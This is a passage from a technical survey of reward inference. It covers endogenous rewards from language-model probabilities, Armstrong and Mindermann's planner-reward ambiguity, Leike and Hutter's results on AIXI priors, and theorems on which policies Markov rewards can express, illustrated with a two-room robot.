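
This is the formula from Cao and colleagues with no discounting and one particular choice of v. Next-token training doesn't determine that choice, because adding the same number to all the scores at a given point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the rewards are summed over a complete answer, the value terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so the total reward ranks answers to the same prompt by their probability. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for models fine-tuned on demonstrations.

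The ranking is about as accurate on average as the best trained reward models it was compared with. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two responses, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70.2 per cent, against 70.1 for the best of four trained models. The ranking did much better than all four on chat, but scored 56.7 per cent on mathematics, against 62.1 for the best of them. The reward also changes with the instructions placed before the question. The model chose correctly on 76.9 per cent of academic examples when given instructions for academic questions, but on only 32 per cent when given instructions for literature and art. These results are good evidence that a model's probabilities carry information about quality, but they don't show that the model pursues quality. A reward that changes this much with the prompt is hard to regard as the model's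 settled goal.

Because many rewards fit the same policy, Li and colleagues prove results about comparisons between answers, not about the true reward.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain is consistent with the theorem, which makes the original model the unique optimum for this reward when the entropy bonus has full weight. The analysis behind the training leaves the bonus out. The best policy then always gives the most probable answer, just as Ditherer's reward without the bonus favours Pacer, so the training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. They argue that a second round would add nothing, since the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

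Sharpening can also do harm. When Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used log π as a reward for creative writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, the text became more predictable and less varied. They call this *triviality bias* and derive it from the missing bonus in the same way. To correct it, they add a weighted log-ratio between a model fine-tuned on good writing and the same model before fine-tuning. This favours words typical of good writing over words that are merely common.

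| Test | Fine-tuned model | Trained on log π | Trained on corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Story continuation and similar tasks | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Mathematics, average of six tests | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

Other language models scored the writing, and the training method compared each group of the model's outputs with a reference text from the data set. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from information outside the model's own probabilities.

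*TOPReward* (2026) shows a vision-language model a video of a robot, along with a statement that the robot completes a given task. The reward is the log-probability that the model answers "True". Because this isn't based on the probabilities of the robot's own actions, the robot can do badly by it, which can't happen when a reward is made from a policy's own probabilities and the bonus or penalty is in place.

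### Whether the reward adds anything to the probabilities

Once the reference model and β are fixed, the log-ratio reward and the policy determine each other, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward therefore contains no information beyond the two models' probabilities, but it can still reveal something that samples from the model would not. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model to prefer genuine Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) over false ones. Its log-ratio reward picked the genuine cycle in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, but the model never produced one. Training can multiply the probability of a correct answer by a large factor and still leave it too small for the answer to appear in samples.

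In the same paper, Razin and colleagues tested whether such a reward captures what the training examples had in common. They trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and then paraphrased the answers. The log-ratio reward ranked only about 2 per cent of the paraphrased pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. A conventional reward model, which adds a scoring layer to the same language model and learns from the same data, ranked all of them correctly. The researchers explain that the log-ratio is tied to particular tokens, so raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. When the subject changed instead of the wording, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, the log-ratio did as well as the conventional model or better.

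Each model that failed on paraphrases is still the unique optimum for its own log-ratio reward, so its optimality is no evidence that the reward matches the preference the trainers had in mind. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises a related concern, that such a reward is tied to the policy's own probabilities, which may be poor.

Someone who applies the reward to a different model makes a further claim. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log-ratio of a teacher model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning as a reward for a student, instead of having the student copy the teacher. Suppose training raises a robot's probability of switching from 50 to 80 per cent, which multiplies its odds of switching by 4. A more capable robot that switches 60 per cent of the time would move to 80 per cent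 if it copied the first. If it is instead trained with the log-ratio as its reward, with β = 1 and its own policy as the reference, its odds go from 1.5 to 6, and it switches 86 per cent of the time.

Whether 86 per cent is an improvement depends on what the first robot was trained to do, which the identity doesn't show. It also depends on whether the log-ratio is still a good guide in situations that only the second robot reaches. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that when a student is trained on text that it writes and a teacher scores, the teacher's scores need to be checked on that text.

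## Letting the planner or the beliefs vary as well

So far, every inference from behaviour to reward has assumed that the agent plans well, or errs in a known way, and that it knows where its actions lead. People often plan badly and believe false things, and trained systems may do the same. If we drop either assumption, an observer can infer much less about the agent's reward from its behaviour.

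*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent plans well. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases, so the policy may serve the reward function well or badly. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

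Their setting is generous to the observer, who knows the environment and the entire policy. Policies are deterministic and depend on the current state, though the state can include the whole history. Rewards depend on the state and action and lie between −1 and 1. Their first theorem is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line: let p return π whatever reward it receives.

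In earlier sections the planner was fixed, and every policy fit some reward (∀π ∃R). If the planner can vary as well, every policy fits every reward under some planner (∀π ∀R ∃p). For example, Pacer fits a reward for being in Right, a reward for being in Left and a reward for never moving, given a suitable planner for each.

The second half of the theorem fixes the planner. If that planner can produce a policy, then some reward makes it do so, which is true by definition. The earlier argument using the indicator reward is more substantive, because it shows that a perfect planner can produce every deterministic policy.

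Suppose there are three candidate rewards: one for being in Right, one for being in Left and one for switching. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward, so there are 4³ = 64 planners. Of these, 16 assign Pacer to any given reward. An observer who considers all 64 planners equally likely, whatever the reward, therefore learns nothing about the reward from watching the robot pace.

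More experiments don't help either. An observer can treat a hundred mazes as one large environment whose state includes which maze the agent is in. The agent's behaviour in all of them is then a single policy, and the theorem applies to it. More experiments helped in Amin and Singh's mazes because the agent was assumed to be optimal.

### Three explanations of Pacer

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy and call them degenerate. One combines zero reward with an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward and returns the policy. Another combines the policy's indicator reward with a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The last combines the negative of the indicator reward with an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Here is how they work for Pacer:

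| Planner | Reward for switching | Reward for staying | Why the robot switches | Return from pacing | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | The planner always returns Pacer | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 is the higher reward | 10 | 10 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 is the lower reward | −10 | 0 |

The greedy planner and the indicator reward together reproduce the policy even when the agent can end the process. If the policy ends the process, an optimal agent may deviate from it to keep collecting the indicator reward. A greedy planner doesn't look ahead, so it ends the process and collects the reward of 1 for doing so.

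Someone who wanted to help Pacer would act differently depending on the pair. With the indifferent planner, nothing anyone does affects the robot's reward. With the greedy planner, the robot is already getting the best return available. With the anti-greedy planner, it is getting the worst, and the kindest thing would be to disconnect its switch control.

The post *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* restates the three pairs as the claims that people are always fully rational, that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences.

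### How costly a wrong guess can be

Suppose the helper has to choose a policy of its own without knowing the true reward. Its regret is the best possible return under that reward minus the return it actually gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann report that, for any policy π, some reward makes the regret at least half as large as the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward:

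max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In the two rooms, returns lie between −10 and 10. If switching earns 1 and staying earns −1, Pacer gets 10 and Sitter gets −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 10 under some reward, including a policy of tossing a coin. If staying in Right earns 1 and everything else earns −1, a coin-tossing robot that starts in Left gets −5.5 on average, while Go-Right gets 8, so the coin-tosser's regret is 13.5.

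The proof pairs each reward with its negative. A policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst returns under R. If R is the reward with the largest gap, at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more.

This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. In its setting, the true reward can be any function from states to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the distortion can be any function. The paper calls its result unsurprising, since the observed reward has no connection with the true one when the distortion is unrestricted. Armstrong and Mindermann's version likewise holds only if every reward remains possible. It describes the worst case but doesn't imply that the worst case is likely.

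### Why short descriptions do not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, which usually eliminates results like this, fails to do so here. They measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Suppose a policy's shortest program is a million bits long, applying a planner to a reward takes 50 bits of program, and building a degenerate pair from a policy takes at most 200 bits. Any pair that produces the policy must then be at least 999,950 bits long, because adding 50 bits to it gives a program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is at most 250 bits longer than the shortest possible pair.

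Reversing both parts of a pair also adds little to the length of its description. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. For Pacer, compare "take the action with the higher reward; switching has reward 1" with "take the action with the lower reward; staying has reward 1". The two descriptions are equally long but attribute opposite preferences to Pacer.

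Other measures of simplicity do no better:

- Counting running time as well as length could penalise the greedy pair, which runs the policy once for each action it compares. It doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once.
- Limiting the length of the reward alone still admits the zero reward, and limiting the length of the planner alone still admits the greedy planner.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

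Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so the policy alone may not contain this information.

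They note that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Their results therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a reward are short to write. What else should count as reasonable is an open problem.

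The main reply is that a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If human behaviour really does come from goals and planning, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and a degenerate pair built from the policy would be slightly longer. The original argument would also seem to count against physics, where empty initial conditions and "laws" that list every event fit all the data. The reply identifies the weak point in that argument, since nobody has proved that the reasonable pair is longer. It is less effective against the reversed pair, because a double negation in a physical theory doesn't change how anyone would use the theory, but a helper who reverses someone's preferences will work against them.

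### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. They compare this with Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. A later post, *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, suggests that a few assumptions are probably enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

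Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and look for the missing information in data. They train a network on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to predict rewards from behaviour without a model of the planner. Suppose a factory has records of robots that were built to prefer Right but tend to pace because of a common fault. The network could learn from these records to treat pacing as a sign of a preference for Right. With unlimited data and standard assumptions, its predictions are the best possible for the kind of behaviour it learned from. The method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training data. This assumption is much weaker than assuming a particular planner, but it could fail for a robot from another factory.

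Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues showing that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

### The same reward with different beliefs

Assuming a perfect planner doesn't remove the ambiguity if the agent's beliefs are unknown. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and trusts his confidence more than the odds. The two rewards are opposites, but her call is rational under either explanation. Inspecting her algorithm could settle the question, but only for someone who knows what its variables stand for.

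Economists who infer preferences from choices often assume that people's beliefs are correct. For example, the full likelihood in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the same transition probabilities for the person's beliefs and for the events that actually followed.

Beliefs can support almost any behaviour even if experience never contradicts them. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in Right, so Go-Right is in fact the best policy. But the robot assigns probability 0.6 to a trap that will throw it into Left and lock the door forever the first time it stays, and probability 0.4 to the rooms being ordinary.

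| Room | Value of pacing for ever | Highest possible value of staying now |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.26 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |
| Right | 4.74 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Pacing is the only optimal policy given these beliefs. Both hypotheses predict the same events for a robot that always switches, so the probability of the trap stays at 0.6 however long it paces.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined. AIXI starts with a prior weight for every computable environment, updates the weights as it observes, and maximises expected discounted reward. The weights depend on a choice of programming language, because environments with shorter programs get more weight. The theorem has these conditions:

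- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sets of actions and of percepts (observations with rewards) are finite, and the discount weights have a finite sum.
- The policy π is deterministic and computable. It may depend on the history.
- ξ is any *universal mixture*, a weighted average that gives positive weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.
- ε is any positive number.

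There is then another universal mixture, ξ′, under which π's action is the only optimal one after any history that is consistent with π and after which π's value under ξ is above ε. Values range from 0 to 1.

The proof builds an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the agent departs from π, and from then on gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ν and ξ predict the same percepts while the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. Following π has value greater than ε under both. Deviating has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its weighted average value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

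*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the conditions on rewards, actions and discounting guarantee that returns are finite and that an optimal policy exists. The condition on π's value matters more, because the risk of a trap deters an agent only if it has reward to lose. Suppose Sitter starts in Left but is rewarded for being in Right. It earns 0 by staying, so any chance that the door works makes switching worthwhile. Under a universal mixture, no policy's value is exactly 0, but the value can fall below ε as disappointing evidence accumulates, and the agent may then give up the policy.

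Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by choosing a small enough ε for a limited number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. A prior that makes AIXI copy a computable policy for 44 steps therefore brings AIXI's value within 0.01 of that policy's value in every environment. If only a fixed number of steps count towards the value, some prior makes each action of even an uncomputable policy uniquely optimal.

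An agent's prior can greatly reduce the reward it earns. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior assigns high probability to disaster if it departs from a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then do worse than a random guesser.

Like an indicator reward, such a prior contains a copy of the policy, so it looks unnatural in an ordinary language. But in the language built for the prior, an ordinary language takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits to describe, or 10 bits when ε is about 0.001. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations to and from a reference language, but then the problem is how to choose the reference language. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about "short" depends on the same choice.

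An experimenter can test the belief in the trap by forcing the robot to stay once. When nothing terrible happens, a robot with the beliefs in the table rules out the trap and settles in Right, while a robot with Pacer's indicator reward goes back to pacing. But an observer who sees the robot pace again could still suppose that it expects the disaster after a second stay. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take, given what observers can't determine about its model of the world.

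Threats about the future cannot influence a version of AIXI that cares only about the next reward, and this version predicts sequences well. Adding exploration also helps because the agent then tests its pessimistic beliefs, but Leike and Hutter point out that it must then take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

### Beliefs under which every policy ties

Beliefs can also make every policy optimal, as a constant reward does. Leike and Hutter show that some universal mixture has this effect if the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. Their construction scrambles the actions with random bits before they reach the environment. The equivalent in the two rooms is a robot that believes a hidden coin toss before each step decides whether its wires are crossed. Whatever it chooses, it expects to end each step in Right half the time. Every policy therefore has the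 same expected return over twenty steps, about 4.39, even though the robot's reward function favors Right.

Leike and Hutter's last result removes the prior altogether. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. They prove that every policy, computable or not, is Pareto optimal in any set that contains all the environments covered by a universal mixture.

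Suppose another policy did at least as well as π in every environment in the set and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history, at a point where later rewards still count. One environment in the set reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store a finite history and a single action, so a program can compute it even if no program can compute π.

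An environment here includes its rewards, so this proof again uses a reward for doing what the policy does. The proof fails if the set of environments excludes those with such rewards. For example, the set might contain only the ordinary two-room environment with the reward for Right, in two versions that start in different rooms. Go-Right then does better than Sitter when starting in Left and equally well when starting in Right, so Sitter is not Pareto optimal.

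## Kinds of reward that cannot make every policy optimal

Leike and Hutter's last proof fails when the set of environments leaves out rewards the proof relies on, and the theorem that every policy is optimal for some reward function can fail for the same reason. If we decide in advance what the reward may depend on and exclude trivial rewards, some policies are not optimal for any remaining reward.

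### Rewards that depend only on the room

By Ng and Russell's condition, two of the four policies, Sitter and Pacer, are optimal for a reward on rooms only if it is the same in both rooms. The other two, Go-Left and Go-Right, are also optimal for rewards that favour the room where they settle.

This is because the robot has the same options for its next room whichever room it is in. Pacer always switches rooms, which is optimal from both rooms only if they are worth the same. The result for Sitter also depends on where the robot can start. If it always starts in Left, Sitter never leaves and is optimal whenever Left is worth at least as much as Right. Pacer visits both rooms wherever it starts, so it is still optimal only if they are worth the same.

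With more rooms, the restriction excludes a much smaller share of policies. Suppose the robot can go from any of n rooms to any other, or stay. Going to a room with the highest reward is then always best, so a policy is optimal exactly when every room it ever goes to has the highest reward. If there is a room the policy never goes to, we can give that room a lower reward than the others, and the policy is optimal for a reward that isn't constant.

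| Rooms | Deterministic policies | Optimal only for constant rewards | Uniquely optimal for some reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3.6 million | 10 |

With ten rooms, all but about one policy in 2,800 are optimal for some non-constant reward on rooms. But such a reward may barely distinguish between rooms. For example, a robot that moves among nine of the rooms in an arbitrary pattern is optimal for a reward of 1 in each of those nine and 0 in the tenth. Far fewer policies are uniquely optimal, because a uniquely optimal policy has to go to the same room from everywhere.

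### Rewards that depend only on the final state

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) restricts the reward further, to a value assigned to the state in which the process ends. The process is deterministic and stops at a fixed time, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Some policies are optimal only when all final states have the same value, and the theorem identifies exactly which ones.

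The proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t. Then

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ reachable in one step,

and a policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

Now suppose that the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states at time t − 1, and that the policy picks A in one state and B in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values are equal.

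An optimal policy that continues from A finishes in a state whose value is V(A, t), and one that continues from B finishes in a state whose value is V(B, t). Since V(A, t) = V(B, t), the two final states must have the same value. Equality is transitive, so when these equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if all the final states have the same value.

Sitter is an example. Both rooms are always within reach, yet at step ten Sitter stays in whichever room it is in, so it can be optimal only if V(Left, 10) = V(Right, 10). Since Sitter also finishes in that room, finishing in Left must be worth the same as finishing in Right. Pacer fails in the same way, while Go-Left and Go-Right pass.

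Some inconsistencies do not prevent a policy from being optimal. Suppose a robot paces for nineteen steps of a twenty-step episode and then makes Go-Left's choice at the last step. Its early choices also require V(Left, 10) = V(Right, 10), but this holds trivially because the robot finishes in Left from either state. The policy is optimal when the reward is for finishing in Left.

For the converse, we group final states that must have equal values. If the policy ends in one group when it could have reached another, we rank the group it ends in higher. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because a cycle would be another inconsistency and we would already have merged its groups. Numbering the groups from lowest to highest gives values under which the policy is optimal, and if there are at least two groups, those values aren't all equal.

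In the two rooms, the theorem excludes half of all policies. A policy that depends on the room and the time makes forty two-way choices in twenty steps, so there are 2⁴⁰ such policies, or about 1.1 trillion. Only the two choices at the last step matter. Half of the policies make the same choices there as Sitter or Pacer, and these are the ones excluded. The rest are optimal for a reward that is higher for ending in one room than in the other, whatever they do in the first nineteen steps.

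The theorem is more informative about worlds where reaching a state takes time. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor of 21 rooms and can move at most one room per step. It needs all twenty of its steps to reach the other end, so if only that end has value, an optimal policy must move toward it at every step.

Wentworth and Lorell stress that their result depends on there being no earlier rewards. Otherwise we could reward the policy for each of its actions, as an indicator reward does. They compare this with electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but a field in a region without charges must satisfy strict equations. Likewise, their result restricts what an agent does at a distance in time from the things it values.

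The theorem also extends to policies that are slightly suboptimal. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value, an inconsistent preference shows that two values differ by at most about ε, not that they are equal. For example, Sitter could be within 0.01 of optimal in the two rooms if the values of the two finishes differed by no more than 0.01.

Uncertainty about the current state is a more serious limitation. Wentworth and Lorell think random transitions would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the agent doesn't know its state, because V is then no longer a function of the state. The agent might also use the world to store information for later. It has no memory apart from the state, and a more realistic version would have to include a separate memory.

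In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one reader accepted the proof but objected that it assumes most of what coherence theorems are usually meant to establish. Those theorems derive a utility function from preferences, while this one starts with values already assigned to outcomes. The objection correctly identifies a limit of the theorem, which can be used to test whether a policy fits a utility function of a given form but gives no reason to expect a capable agent to have such a function.

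### Sets and orderings of policies

Abel and colleagues restrict the reward less, allowing it to depend on states, actions and next states, but ask it to do more. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse,
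- a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some policies against each other and may leave other pairs unranked,
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed length.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. The theorem that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some reward covers only the simplest task, a set containing one policy, provided that policies don't differ only in unreachable states.

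The counterexample is the task "choose each action in exactly one state". In the two rooms, the policies that do this are Go-Left and Go-Right, which can't both be optimal unless Sitter and Pacer are too. The four policies form fifteen non-empty sets. For nine of these sets, some reward makes exactly the policies in the set optimal. No reward does this for the other six, which are Go-Left with Go-Right, Sitter with Pacer, and all four sets of three.

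Abel and colleagues use an agent that alternates between two states whichever action it takes, and show that a reward depending only on the current state and action also can't express the task as an ordering of trajectories. Call the actions 1 and 2, and write r₁, r₂ for their rewards in the first state and q₁, q₂ for their rewards in the second. Over two steps, the good trajectories, which take each action once, earn r₁ + γq₂ and r₂ + γq₁. The bad ones, which repeat an action, earn r₁ + γq₁ and r₂ + γq₂. The two good trajectories together earn the same total as the two bad ones, so they can't both earn more than both bad ones. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, and neither does changing where the actions lead.

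A weaker standard allows acceptable policies to have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This makes some sets expressible, such as the set of every policy except Sitter, for which a reward of 1 per switch works. If a coin toss decides the starting room, Pacer earns 10, Go-Left and Go-Right earn 0.5 each, and Sitter earns 0. The set of just Go-Left and Go-Right still fails, because the average of their returns always lies between Sitter's return and Pacer's.

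#### An algorithm that finds the reward or rules it out

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists, and return one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first computes the discounted number of times each policy visits each state-action pair. A policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these counts, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is 0, no reward expresses the task.

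Comparing every acceptable policy with every unacceptable one would take too long, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues need to check only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through the fringe before it becomes acceptable. It is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than all the acceptable ones.

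For the set containing only Go-Left, the fringe is Sitter and Pacer. With a coin toss for the starting room, the discounted steps are:

| Policy | Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Switch in Right | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Left | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sitter | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pacer | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If each reward must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible ε is 5, and the only reward function that achieves it is Go-Left's indicator reward, which gives 1 for staying in Left or switching in Right and 0 otherwise. For the set containing Go-Left and Go-Right, the largest ε is 0.

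The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the task when rewards can take any value. Restricting Alice to a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, makes designing a reward for an ordering of policies NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

#### How many tasks a reward can express

Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward function can't express a set of acceptable policies by running the algorithm on 200 random sets for each setting. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the policies within each set differed more from one another.

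For any single policy, some reward makes it optimal, but for most sets of policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Four states, all reachable, and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. A reward can make exactly two of them optimal only if the two differ in a single state, because otherwise policies that combine their actions are optimal too. This holds for 324 of the 3,240 pairs, or 10 per cent. Of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of any size, 2,401 can be the exact set of optimal policies for some reward.

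In another experiment, Abel and colleagues designed a reward for two cautious policies in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. They trained one agent with this reward and another with the usual one, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and averaged 50 runs of each. The first agent learned one of the two policies. The second did not quite match either, because the usual reward favours different behaviour near the fire.

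Using several rewards at once avoids this limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, suppose Alice counts discounted switches and accepts a policy only if its average count is at least 0.4 and at most 0.6. Go-Left and Go-Right both score 0.5 and pass, while Pacer scores 10 and Sitter scores 0, so both fail. The lower limit alone would also accept Pacer, and the upper limit alone would also accept Sitter.

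### One reward for several environments

An action can have different effects in different environments, so a reward that works in one may fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove this with a pair of environments in which the two actions have opposite effects, like the robot with intact and with crossed wires. Suppose Alice wants the robot to choose stay in Left and switch in Right, whichever way it is wired. With intact wires, this policy takes the robot to Left, so a reward on rooms that favours Left makes it optimal. With crossed wires, the same policy takes the robot to Right, so the reward must favour Right instead. No single reward on rooms can therefore make the policy optimal in both environments.

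The proof covers only rewards on states, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions. This task isn't one of them, because Go-Left's indicator reward is given for the required choices whatever the wires do.

If the robot instead ends up in Left under both wirings, it has to choose different actions under each. An indicator reward on rooms and actions then fits its behavior under only one wiring, while a reward of 1 for each step in Left fits it under both.

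Under each wiring, a deterministic policy can make the robot settle in Left, settle in Right, stay where it is, or change rooms at every step. That gives sixteen combinations for the two wirings. The table shows how many of them a single reward can make uniquely optimal under both wirings.

| The reward may depend on | Combinations out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Room | 2 |
| Room and action | 14 |
| Room, action and next room | 16 |
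| Room, action and wiring | 16 |

The two exceptions for rewards on rooms and actions are the robot that remains where it is under both wirings and the robot that changes rooms at every step under both. Take the robot that always remains. Let a and b be the rewards for stay and switch in Left, and d and c the rewards for stay and switch in Right. It must never gain by changing rooms once and then remaining there, which gives four conditions:

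| Wires | From Left | From Right |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10a ≥ b + 9d | 10d ≥ c + 9a |
| Crossed | 10b ≥ a + 9c | 10c ≥ d + 9b |

The left-hand sides add up to 10(a + b + c + d), and so do the right-hand sides. Every condition must therefore be an equality, and solving the equations gives a = b = c = d, so the reward must be constant. A similar sum shows the same for the robot that always changes rooms.

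So the universal result already fails for rewards on states and actions if the same reward must work in two environments. It holds again if the reward can also depend on the next room, because the action and the next room together show which wiring is in use. For example, a reward of 1 for landing in a different room makes it optimal for the robot to always change rooms.

Abel and colleagues handle several environments by combining the inequalities from all of them into one linear programme. Solving it either gives a reward that expresses the task in every environment or shows that no such reward exists.

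### How a richer state restores the universal result

The count in the last row of the table is sixteen because the wiring is treated as part of the state, just as a hundred mazes can be treated as one large environment. Any behavior of the robot under the two wirings is then a single policy on four states, with its own indicator reward.

The same step overcomes this limit for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the robot has a lamp that is on if its last action was switch and off if it was stay. The state now consists of the room and whether the lamp is on. A reward of 1 for each step with the lamp on makes Pacer uniquely optimal, which no reward on rooms alone could do. In general, if the state includes the previous state and action, a reward on state-action pairs can be rewritten as a reward on states that arrives one step later.

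A final state can also include a record of the whole episode, such as a permanent log of the robot's moves. We can then assign a value of 1 to final states whose log shows every move agreeing with the policy, and 0 to all others. This is Dewey's utility function on histories, rewritten as a value on final states.

A single lamp could replace the log if it turned on at the first departure from the policy and stayed on. Assigning a value of 1 to finishing with the lamp off makes the policy uniquely optimal. This value function is as simple as possible, but the rule for the lamp contains a copy of the policy. With the log, the state description is simple and the copy is in the value function instead.

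Several comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* rely on this. Steve Byrnes pointed out that the theorem rules out no behaviour if the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet. Only one route then leads to each final state, so every route is the best way to reach its final state. Another reader described a building where the agent enters by a front door or a side door and can then go to either of two prize rooms. No values on the prize rooms alone can strictly favour room A for agents from the front door and room B for agents from the side door. If the state also records the door, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and suitable values can favour that behaviour. Wentworth agreed.

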